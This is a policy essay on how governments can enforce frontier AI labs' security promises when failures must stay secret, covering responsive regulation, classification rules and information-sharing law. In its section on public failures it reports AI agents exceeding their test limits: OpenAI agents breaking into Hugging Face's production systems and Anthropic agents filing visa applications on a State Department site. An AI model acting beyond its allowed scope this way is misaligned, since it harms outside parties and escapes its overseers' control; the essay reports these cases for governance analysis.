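# Enforcing AI Lab Security Commitments When Failures Must Stay Secret

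## Responsive regulation and its dependence on outside observers

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models and methods are worth stealing. A trained model is a set of files that an intruder can copy, and a departing employee can take knowledge of the methods used to build it. A government that wants these companies to defend themselves against foreign spies can write binding rules and send inspectors, or it can collect commitments from the labs and work with them to carry those out. The cooperative approach is a form of co-regulation, in which firms and government share the work of setting, checking and enforcing standards.

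Co-regulation needs a way to deal with firms that break their promises. Where no statute provides a penalty, officials rely on soft levers, which are forms of pressure that need no fine, prosecution or binding order. For example, a critical report can embarrass a company, especially if journalists cover it and campaign groups ask why nothing has changed. These levers depend on publicity, so they are poorly suited to lab security. A security failure here means a breach, or the absence of a promised defence, that exposes a lab's models, secrets or systems. Officials may know of a failure only through classified information, which they cannot freely publish. Even when nothing is classified, publicly describing an unrepaired weakness helps intruders exploit it.

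How much enforcement is possible when failures must stay secret depends on what enforcement normally relies on. The best-known account is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), whose central advice is that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not cooperate. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) criticises the theory but calls it hugely influential.

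### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite argued against both the view that companies obey only under threat and the view that persuasion is enough. Braithwaite had spent years observing and interviewing managers and inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and he thought each view was half right. The same manager could be calculating one month and conscientious the next. Calculating managers exploit a regulator who only persuades, while conscientious managers resent being treated as crooks, and some stop trying.

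The enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's responses from persuasion, used often, at the wide base to severe sanctions, used rarely, at the narrow top. Suppose a workplace-safety inspector finds a metal press running without its guard. She explains the danger, and the manager agrees to fit one. If he has not done so when she returns, she sends a warning letter. Further refusal brings a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown of the plant, and finally the permanent loss of its licence. The firm can stop the escalation at any point by fitting the guard, and the inspector then returns to persuasion. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, adds that a skilled inspector announces the next step in advance. She might impose no penalty this time but warn that she will have to stop the production line if the problem has returned by her next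 visit. A manager who has accepted this beforehand is more likely to see the sanction as fair.

Moderate penalties matter as much as the most severe one. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the stations know this. With a full range of penalties, the regulator always has a next step that the public will tolerate. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a survey of ninety-six Australian regulators that found a group with enormous powers they almost never used, including a central bank that could take over other banks. They admit that the survey could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest.

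The reasoning behind responsive regulation comes from a repeated game that the political scientist John Scholz applied to regulation. In any single round, the firm does best by cheating a lenient regulator, and the regulator does best by cracking down on a cooperating firm. If both do this, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the game is repeated, a regulator who starts leniently, punishes cheating promptly and forgives once the firm complies can make cooperation the better choice for both sides. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, requires the regulator to notice the cheating.

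A separate pyramid applies to whole industries. Its base is self-regulation. The next layer is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firms do not. The third layer is command regulation with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the peak is command regulation with automatic punishment. Firms at the base cooperate voluntarily because they know that the state could impose binding rules instead, an effect political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". Ayres and Braithwaite describe trade associations that press their members to comply because they fear a political backlash that would bring in harsher rules. Such a backlash can happen only if voters or legislators learn of the failure, so this is the first point at which the theory depends on outside observers.

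Publicity also needs an audience, and the audience depends on its purpose. Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse had interviewed executives at large companies that had been through scandals, and found that they valued a good reputation for its own sake, even where profits had not suffered. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore count adverse publicity as a sanction, though the interviews covered how executives felt and did not measure what their firms did next. This sanction works through the general public. Ayres and Braithwaite also advise regulators to publicise any severe punishment they impose, so that every other firm learns how far the agency will go. That warning only has to reach the industry, and they expect word of mouth to carry it.

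### Capture and the third party

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public, is a particular problem for responsive regulation because the theory recommends that regulators cooperate with firms. The survey of Australian agencies found cooperative enforcement most often where an agency dealt with few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms, and where many inspectors had come from that industry. Each of these conditions also makes it easier for an agency to grow too close to a firm, or for an inspector to take bribes. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and bind them with detailed rules, but these remove the familiarity and flexibility that cooperation depends on.

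Ayres and Braithwaite set the problem out in a small model, which a little relabelling makes easy to follow. Let G be what a cheating firm gains when the regulator overlooks the cheating instead of punishing it, and H the damage that the regulator's mission suffers. An independent regulator considers only H. A captured one gives the firm's interests a weight α, somewhere between 0 and 1, and its own mission the remaining 1 − α. It punishes only if (1 − α)H is greater than αG. When G and H are equal, punishment stops once α reaches one half. Lobbying, friendship and bribes all raise α, and a firm that can bring α to the critical level for a cost L will find it worth paying whenever L is less than G. (Some sympathy for the firm does good, in their view, because it keeps regulators from harassing companies that are cooperating.)

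Their answer is tripartism, which makes a public interest group a full participant in regulation alongside the firm and the agency. If there are N such groups, each able to take the firm to court, the firm has to win over all of them as well as the agency. Assuming each costs the same to win over, the total cost rises from L to (N + 1)L while the gain stays at G. If even one campaigner can't be bought, everything the firm spends on the others and the agency is wasted.

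The group needs three rights for this to work. Workplace safety is again the clearest example, and the third party there is an elected union safety representative.

The right to information gives the group and all its members access to all the information the regulator has. The representative walks round the factory with the inspector and receives the report and the letters that follow, so the agency can no longer quietly ignore a violation. Less obviously, access also helps the group judge which firms to attack. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying will sometimes attack a compliant firm and leave a cheating one alone, and both mistakes make cheating more attractive. In the model, a group with no information does best by attacking regardless of what the firm does.

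A seat at the negotiation lets the representative question the inspector and the manager while they settle what the firm must do. This prevents private bargains and protects honest ones from being overturned later. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a firm that buys pollution equipment under a plan agreed with the agency. An environmental group then hears of the plan and protests so strongly that the agency demands a different solution. Had the group been present at the negotiation, it could have objected before the firm spent the money.

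If the group can sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator, the agency cannot end a matter by doing nothing. This right also gives the group weight in negotiations, where the other two parties could otherwise ignore it. But the group can sue only over violations it knows about, so the right is of little use without access to the information.

Companies can capture interest groups as well as agencies. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to guard against this, rather than appointing another guardian to watch each guardian. Rival groups stand ready to take over a captured group's role, and members can remove captured leaders. For this to work, details of regulatory deals must be "freely available to all individual members" of many groups. One trusted observer with special permission to see the files would only partly meet that condition, because nobody could check what the observer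 did with the knowledge.

### Recruiting partners

Climbing the pyramid takes money, skilled staff and a credible threat at the top, which many governments lack. Braithwaite therefore proposed a version for weak regulators, called networked escalation, that adds allies at each layer instead of harsher penalties. He credits it to an insight of his colleague Peter Drahos. The regulator still begins with self-regulation. If that fails, it recruits two partners, perhaps a campaign group and a professional body, and if their combined pressure fails, it recruits two more.

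Braithwaite's worked example puts a small human rights organisation in the regulator's place. It first names and shames abusers on its own, then brings in Human Rights Watch and the American embassy, and later United Nations agencies, another embassy or an investigative journalist. The organisation escalates by drawing on the strength of others without becoming stronger itself. It can do this only if it already has enough connections, and Braithwaite notes that most actors in a network do not.

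Recruiting a partner this way means telling another party what happened. If the partner applies pressure by naming and shaming, the facts must also be fit to publish. Some other partners Braithwaite describes can apply pressure without a public audience, if somebody shows them the evidence. Global accounting firms, which he and Drahos found to be the most important regulators of corporate fraud in developing economies, read a company's books from the inside. A police attaché at an embassy may share secrets with local police that she keeps from her own ambassador.

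### Objections

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this objection. They concede that a union leader may win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and they report a study by Scholz of thirty-four American states in which greater labour involvement went with less effective safety enforcement. However, Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself produce complaints. Their main reply is that excluding a group makes it zealous. It then has every reason to press each legal advantage it gets, whereas sharing in decisions would give it something to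 lose.

The evidence for that reply is thin. Joseph Rees studied American worksites where joint committees of managers and workers handled safety. He found that the committees settled most problems by consensus, but that in serious disputes the managers sometimes made the decision themselves and the workers deferred. Ayres and Braithwaite take this as a sign that third parties are more often too weak than too zealous. In *Tripartism* (1991), the article version of the argument, they call their case "purely theoretical".

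Baldwin and Black object, more practically, that responsive regulation covers how an agency should treat a violation once it has found one, but offers little on how to find violations or judge whether the agency's methods are working. In their example of sea fishing, boats moved about, inspectors reached only a small share of vessels and landings, and the quota system relied on crews' own reports. Nobody could determine how many infringements went undetected, so the responsible British department could not tell whether its enforcement was succeeding.

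The original book on responsive regulation partly explains how regulators can detect violations. Employees give tip-offs to friendly inspectors, and Braithwaite's team found that a nursing home inspection rarely passed without one. Residents also see problems, such as cold food, between the yearly inspections. Third parties can therefore help detect violations as well as act as a check on the agency. This works for nursing homes but much less well for fisheries. Espionage is closer to the fisheries case, because the intruder works hard to stay unseen and the company may not know that it has lost anything.

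Baldwin and Black also doubt that escalating enforcement step by step suits catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to start with some of its toughest measures. Braithwaite favors starting with dialogue even for a nuclear power plant, but only as a presumption that compelling reasons can override. That exception could matter a good deal for an AI lab, because no later penalty can retrieve a model that a foreign intelligence service has already copied.

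A last complaint is about how regulators have used the theory. The subtitle of *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) refers to the price paid for that influence, and one answer is that regulators adopted the escalating sanctions without the democratic part. Baldwin and Black's summary of the theory, as applied to enforcement, lists disapproval of wrongdoing, respect for the firm and escalation, but doesn't mention an outside group. Braithwaite's later work gives outside scrutiny a larger role. In 2005 he described accountability as a circle in which agencies, courts, companies and campaigners all watch one another. On his website he ranks flexible listening above the pyramid and warns that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation, so by his account an agency that uses the pyramid but excludes outsiders is leaving out the more important part of the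 theory.

### The missing observer in lab security

A security partnership between a government and a frontier lab excludes outsiders by design. The officials and the lab's own security staff may know that a promised defence is missing, but campaign groups, journalists, rival labs and most legislators do not, and an official who told them could be committing a crime. A public interest group therefore cannot ask for the regulator's file, does not know that a negotiation is under way, and cannot sue over a failure it has never heard of. In the model, N falls to zero and the price of capture drops back to L. Frontier labs also come close to meeting the conditions that the Australian survey linked to cosy enforcement, because they are few, belong to one industry, and are likely to deal with the same small circle of specialists year after year. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that regulators who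 want to be tough without spoiling a friendly relationship often leak to an interest group and let it apply the pressure, but that is not an option when the material is classified. The agency can still talk to the lab and use whatever penalties the law lets it impose in private, but only the agency and the lab can know whether it does so when it should.

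## What secrecy rules withhold, from whom, and for which uses

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a frontier lab's build system, which turns source code into the software the lab runs. The lab had promised the government that a second engineer would approve every change before it entered that system. It never put that control in place, and the intruders are exploiting its absence. The officials who work with the lab want it to keep its promise, but different rules govern each fact they know.

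Secrecy rules can create three separate barriers. A ban on publication stops officials from telling the public. A limit on access stops them from telling particular people, who may include the lab's own managers. A use restriction lets an agency hold information but not use it for enforcement or other stated purposes.

A publication ban removes adverse publicity as a sanction and weakens the threat that government will step in if self-regulation fails. Penalties that work in private can survive. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three compliance regimes for AI developers, two of which include public disclosure of noncompliance as an enforcement tool. One of these, a set of standards enforced by the government, would still have corrective action plans, graduated penalties and the power to suspend operations. The other, a voluntary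 certification scheme run by the industry, would lose more because firms would join mainly to avoid the bad reputation of being uncertified.

An access limit excludes the third party in tripartism and prevents an agency from recruiting partners as Braithwaite suggests. It can also interfere with persuasion at the base of the pyramid. If a lab manager has no clearance (a government decision that a person or company may be trusted with classified information), the official may be unable to tell the manager what is wrong or why it is urgent.

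A use restriction lets an agency persuade a lab to comply but blocks the penalties it would turn to if persuasion failed. The agency may know everything and be free to discuss it with the lab, yet be unable to use that knowledge to impose a fine. In the repeated game behind responsive regulation, this regulator can see cheating but cannot punish it.

### What the government may classify

Classified information is information the government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out the American rules. As issued, it has four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

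- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, and also the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure where these relate to national security.
- The official judges that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

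The expected damage determines the level. "Confidential" requires damage, "Secret" requires serious damage, and "Top Secret" requires exceptionally grave damage.

The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates may classify information or delegate that power in writing. Nobody at a lab can classify information. If a government contractor produces something it believes should be classified, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide. Applying an existing classification to a new document takes no special authority. Anyone who summarises a classified report must carry its markings over, so a supervising official's memo about the build system is subject to the same restrictions as the intelligence it draws on.

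For a lab, the condition about ownership and control matters most. If its engineers never installed a safeguard, their knowledge that it is missing belongs to the lab, as does any internal audit that records it. Even an extremely serious failure isn't classified for that reason alone, because expected damage is only one of the four conditions. A government report describing the same gap can meet all four, so the same fact can be classified in an agency's files and unclassified in the lab's. An audit that the lab carries out for the government does meet the ownership condition, because the order covers information that a company produces on the government's behalf.

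The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal an association that none reveals alone, and if that association meets the usual tests for classification. A government table showing which labs lack which defences could be classified on this basis, even if each entry looked harmless.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". They therefore may not classify the broken promise to spare the lab embarrassment or to hide their own failure to check on it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because it depends on the official's purpose. If publication would expose the source, officials can classify a report that also embarrasses everyone involved, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to the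 decision. Officials should leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt the need for secrecy, but that instruction creates no right enforceable in court.

People who legitimately hold the information have a better chance of contesting its classification. The order encourages them to challenge classifications they think improper, even if they work outside the agency that made the decision. It also requires agencies to provide an impartial review and protect challengers from retribution. A cleared employee of the lab could presumably use this procedure, but a journalist could not.

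### Who may see it

To see classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information, so a clearance alone doesn't give access to all classified information. The agency that produced a report can also require others to ask permission before passing it on. The officials who deal with the lab might therefore have the intelligence about its build system but be unable to show it to the lab's cleared head of security.

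There may be few lab staff with the clearance to see classified information. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent centre where intelligence agencies and AI companies would share classified information about threats. Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow, and the cleared group to stay small and limited to American citizens. She thinks sharing sensitive intelligence widely inside the labs is neither realistic nor appropriate, especially where foreign nationals work.

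Several procedures allow more information to be shared despite the limit on access. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and when the classified part is small, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Hersman recommends "tear line" products, versions written at a lower level of classification so that more people can read them, and one-time briefings for people who need a single sensitive item. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. The agency must keep the disclosure small and report it to the originator, and the information stays classified. The agency head would have to judge whether spies in a lab's build system amount to such an emergency.

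Agencies can also give advice without mentioning the intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods, but notes that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. In the example, officials could advise every lab to require a second approval for changes to its build system. This would protect the source well, but the lab would not learn that an intruder was already inside or that the government knew about the broken promise, so it would feel little pressure.

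Officials who classify information must set a date or event for its release, normally no more than ten years away, or up to twenty-five where the sensitivity requires it. The order allows longer for information that would clearly reveal a human source. Failures may therefore become public eventually, but a reputational penalty that arrives after ten years does little to deter the managers who made the decision. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so officials may be unable to confirm a newspaper story that is entirely correct.

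### Confidentiality without classification

Unclassified information can also be hard to publish. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts some information, including confidential business information. A lab's description of its defences could fall under this exemption if the agency held a copy. The exemption limits what the public can obtain, but it doesn't by itself require anyone in the agency to have a clearance.

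Congress gave much stronger protection to some of the information that companies volunteer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers cyber threat indicators, which are broadly the technical signs of an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures against them. Under the provisions now in the U.S. Code, an indicator that a company gives the government under the Act counts as "voluntarily shared information". Agencies must withhold it from the public "without discretion", and state and local disclosure laws can't require its release. The company can also designate the material as its own commercial and proprietary information, and keeps any trade secret protection it had.

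The words "without discretion" mean that an official who thought publicity would move a stubborn lab could not choose to release the indicators. The Act also exempts this sharing from rules on ex parte communications, which restrict private contact between one side and a decision-maker. Much like the third party's seat at the negotiation, those rules make it harder for a firm and an agency to settle things alone. A lab that volunteers information can thus obtain more secrecy for it than the general business exemption would provide.

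Contracts can also require secrecy. A lab may agree to show officials its security plans only if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, and under the U.S. Code, the 2015 Act leaves existing and future contracts between companies and agencies intact. Unlike classification, such an agreement is under the lab's control. The lab can release the agency from its promise at any time, but it has little reason to do so when the information concerns its own failure. An agency that signs a broad agreement at the start of a partnership may therefore give the lab a veto over public disclosure. The agency could avoid this by writing exceptions into the agreement before signing, such as the right to report a missing defence to a legislative committee.

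Export controls may also discourage disclosure, according to Hersman. These laws restrict the sharing of sensitive weapons-related information, and a lab that passes on a controlled finding risks civil penalties or prosecution, so saying nothing is safer. The controls have little to do with an uninstalled approval step, but they could matter if the intruders were looking for the results of a test on biological weapons.

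### Information an agency may not use against the firm

Besides banning publication, the 2015 Act lets agencies use the indicators and defensive measures they receive under it only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and preventing specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Agencies may also use the information to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets. If the lab sends the government traces of the intrusion, prosecutors can use them to prosecute the spies.

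The government may not use the same traces to regulate the lab's lawful activities, and the Act expressly counts enforcement action as regulation. Breaking a voluntary promise is often lawful, so the ban would often cover the lab's failure. It also covers what a company does to comply with mandatory standards. Officials could presumably still press the lab in private to install the missing control, since protecting a system from attack is a cybersecurity purpose, but if the lab refused, they couldn't fine it based on the shared traces. The Act also creates no duty to act on a threat indicator, so a lab that ignores a government warning has not broken this law.

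Congress accepted this because companies are less willing to give information to a body that may punish them for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, which compared the bills that led to the Act, found that the bills generally limited government use of shared information, especially for regulation, and addressed concerns about misuse. Inspectors in the fisheries case that Baldwin and Black described faced a similar problem, because they depended on the crews' own reports. A regulator that punishes firms based on what they volunteer may soon receive less information. A use restriction reduces the regulator's power to punish but may help it detect more violations.

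Hersman proposes the same arrangement for AI. Companies in her proposed centre would report suspicious activity and foreign targeting, regulators and law enforcement would be barred from using the reports to punish them, and those acting in good faith would get some protection from liability. She argues that trust is already low because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 over a security weakness whose importance the company disputed. CSET adds that firms may hesitate to report incidents of harm for fear of damaging their reputations. A ban on regulatory use doesn't remove that fear, so the 2015 Act also needs its confidentiality provisions.

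There is little evidence that the restriction itself increases sharing. The Act has lapsed twice, but the lapses are a weak test. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. This is one person's impression, and short extensions kept the protections in force for most of that period. The Act also combines the ban on regulatory use with protection from lawsuits, antitrust law and disclosure, so even a clear fall in sharing wouldn't show which protection firms had missed.

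The restriction applies only to information that companies provide under the Act, so it doesn't cover what an intelligence agency learns from its own source. It leaves other legal duties to report in place, and officials may use information from another lawful disclosure even if it duplicates what a company has already shared. A lab therefore can't make a fact unusable by volunteering it first, because an agency that obtains the same fact through an inspection or a compulsory report can act on it.

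A law Congress passed in 2022 will require companies in critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once the government issues its final rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* describes missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026, followed by a new target of September 2026. From an intrusion report, the government would learn about an attack the lab had noticed, but not necessarily that the lab had never installed a defence it promised.

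The 2015 Act also lets agencies with specific authority to regulate cybersecurity use shared information when writing new regulations. This preserves part of the shadow of hierarchy, the threat of government intervention that encourages companies to regulate themselves. If several labs reported intrusions through unprotected build systems, a regulator with that authority could require the whole industry to protect them, even though it couldn't use the reports to punish the labs that submitted them.

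### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026, under a temporary extension. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and for six weeks companies had no legal protection for sharing, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Congress restored it, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026 and revived it in early February. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the current end date and describes a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035.

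The Senate has not agreed to a long renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The temporary extension depends on government funding legislation, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that Congress was still divided over spending totals as the December deadline approached.

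A lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would free the government to act on new submissions and give companies a reason to stop making them. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, a legal note on the 2025 expiry, lists the restrictions on regulatory use among the protections that disappeared, and warns that sharing might suffer. The Act's coverage of AI labs' information is also somewhat uncertain. Daniel thinks its definitions could stretch to much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

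### Secrets that outsiders know about

The public can know that a secret exists without knowing what it is. Suppose the government announces that it reviews every frontier lab's defences each year and keeps the results classified. Journalists can then ask whether this year's review took place, legislators can demand a briefing, and campaigners can ask for someone independent to read the findings, even though none of them knows what the review found.

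If the government never mentions the reviews, outsiders have no reason to ask about them. The executive order allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it has a requested record when the record's existence is itself classified. The requester then can't tell whether the agency is withholding a damning report or has never examined the lab.

Whether outsiders know that a review exists affects enforcement more than how much detail is withheld. If they know, they can at least check that the agency is doing something and press for a better arrangement if its answers seem evasive. A hidden review depends entirely on the people inside it. Some purposes do require hiding a review. For example, announcing an urgent inspection of one lab's build system could warn the intruders. That reason applies to a particular operation, and much less to the existence of a regular programme covering every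 lab.

Outsiders who know of a record can also request its declassification and appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. But the agency may classify a record after receiving a request for it, if the record meets the usual tests for classification. The agency must decide document by document, and a senior official must take part in or direct the decision.

### The build system, fact by fact

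The table lists each fact in the example separately. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the lab is not working as a government contractor on the system in question, and that it later finds traces of the intruder in its own records and shares them under the 2015 Act.

| Fact | Rule that restricts it | Who may still be told |
|---|---|---|
| The lab promised to require a second approval | None if the promise is public; otherwise any non-disclosure agreement that covers it | Anyone, or those whom the agreement allows |
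| A secret source supplied the intelligence | Classification, to protect sources and methods | Cleared people with a need to know, which may include nobody at the lab |
| A foreign service is inside the build system, according to that source | Classification, and possibly the originating agency's control over onward sharing | Cleared lab staff with a need to know; uncleared staff in an emergency |
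| The control is missing, according to the agency's report | Classification, if the report meets all four conditions | Cleared people with a need to know; others through a version at a lower level |
| The control is missing, according to the lab's own audit | The lab's own confidentiality rules and contracts | Anyone the lab chooses, including its board |
| The lab's records contain traces of an intruder, which it shares under the 2015 Act | The Act's ban on public release by agencies and its use restriction | Federal agencies for the permitted purposes; anyone else the lab may lawfully tell |

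Officials could start by giving the lab a version of the intelligence that omits the source and suggests checking who has been changing its build system. The lab's engineers might then find the intruder themselves. The lab would then have its own unclassified evidence, which its managers could discuss with uncleared colleagues and directors. Starting this way would let officials avoid much of the access limit without revealing how they knew.

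If the lab then volunteers that evidence under the 2015 Act, the officials can discuss it more easily but can't use it to penalise the lab. They still have the original intelligence, which the Act doesn't restrict. However, a company that contests a penalty will normally expect to see the evidence against it, and disclosing the intelligence could expose the source. The agency would need to show in some other way that the control was missing, most simply by inspecting the build system under a right of entry the lab had already accepted. An inspector could see that no second approval was required without knowing anything about the spy.

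## Which AI lab failures have become public, and which oversight arrangements are secret

The broken promise about the build system would be unusually hard to publicise, because officials first learned of it from a secret source. Some real failures at frontier labs have been much easier to expose. In 2026, federal prosecutors, a newspaper and a company that AI agents had attacked each made one public. During the same months, the White House refused to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, although officials had indicated that it was unclassified.

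### Three failures that became public

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Justice Department's account in Asianet Newsable, the recorder was hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television. The complaint alleges that staff used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with government.

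OpenAI itself found the recorder and went to the FBI. Quinn, in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, quotes the company's statement that the employee had planted it a few days earlier. OpenAI added that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied source code, customer data or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. OpenAI made this assessment while the FBI was still investigating, and the charge is an allegation. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, later cited the case when he warned that labs face commercial and state-sponsored espionage, but he did not say that a state was behind the bugging.

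Containment failures, in which agents act outside their test limits, became public by other routes. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A rule requiring labs to report their own failures would therefore not have produced a report before then.

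In a smaller incident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk credits the New York Times with the story, which was public by 17 October, when Clayton discussed it on television. He said officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent it from happening again. On the enforcement pyramid, this was persuasion, which officials could apply in private.

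| Case | Type | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder in an OpenAI conference room | Alleged espionage by an employee | Prosecutors, after OpenAI went to the FBI | Less than three weeks after the arrest |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | Containment failure at the lab; intrusion at the victim | The victim | Three days after the attack ended |
| Visa applications by Anthropic agents | Containment failure | A newspaper | About two months after the last application and five after the first |

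Each case involved somebody besides the lab and the officials who work with it on security. Hugging Face had to inform its own customers, prosecutors had to take their case to court, and the visa applications arrived at a website that Anthropic did not run. The hypothetical lab with the unprotected build system has no such outsider, because its intruders want to stay hidden and nobody else's systems have stopped working.

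OpenAI's statement about the recorder describes how the company caught its employee, but does not address whether any defence it had promised should have stopped him. Publicity mostly follows incidents, whether or not the lab broke a promise. Finding and reporting a spy may bring a lab a good deal of bad press, but a lab that skips a promised control gets none if it isn't attacked.

### What the cases cannot show

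Three cases are too few to show how often labs fail or what share of failures becomes public. They also don't include every known incident. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Hugging Face attack as the most notable in a wave of autonomous cybersecurity breaches. Nobody outside government can say how many quieter failures officials know about, and officials cannot count undetected ones.

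A list of public incidents will also include too few thefts relative to containment failures, even if thefts are common. Agents that attack another company or fill in government forms leave traces on other people's computers. But someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original in place, and the only traces may be in the lab's own records.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because failures that take longer to become public are more likely to be missing from it. Suppose twenty failures happen in one year, and ten become public after a month and the other ten after three years. A list drawn up soon after the end of that year would contain only the first ten and show an average delay of one month. The true average for all twenty is eighteen and a half months. The failures missing from the table would include any that become public only when a classified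 record reaches its release date.

The claim that these failures cannot be made public is therefore too broad. Prosecutors described the alleged espionage at OpenAI in detail, down to the wrapping on the device, because the evidence came from a search of the company's own office. The claim is much stronger when officials know about a failure only through intelligence, or when the lab has not yet repaired it. None of the three cases clearly met either condition.

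### Testing agreements

Much of the government's oversight of frontier labs relies on voluntary arrangements. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before their release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its recently renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards so it could test for national security risks. SecureWorld says every major American lab takes part, though it does not name Meta.

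As SecureWorld describes them, these tests examine what a model can do and how easily somebody could misuse it, not how well the lab guards the model. A lab could do well in all of them and still let one engineer change its build system without a second approval.

CAISI is also in a weak position to press anyone. It has no permanent legal standing, and its appointed director, Collin Burns, lasted four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He lost the job after White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares. The survey of Australian agencies that Ayres and Braithwaite cite gives some reason to worry about officials who come from the industry they oversee. But few people outside the labs know how frontier models work, so an agency that rules out former lab staff may have trouble finding qualified testers.

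### The June order and the June directive

President Trump created a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also sets up a process for deciding which unreleased models count as "covered frontier models", and it calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government exclusive access to such a model for up to thirty days before release. Certain "trusted partners" would also get the model before the general public.

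The government had earlier considered a tougher plan with a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit against the government, so it gives only one side. According to the filing, the bureau had never used its export-control power in this way. The bureau first let an undisclosed set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

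That suspension could not have been kept secret, because customers everywhere lost a product at once. Around the same time, however, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners after officials asked it to, without a public order. The shadow of hierarchy is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, though it may also have had its own reasons. Either way, private pressure worked without a formal sanction, and the public did not learn who the partners were or how the government had chosen them.

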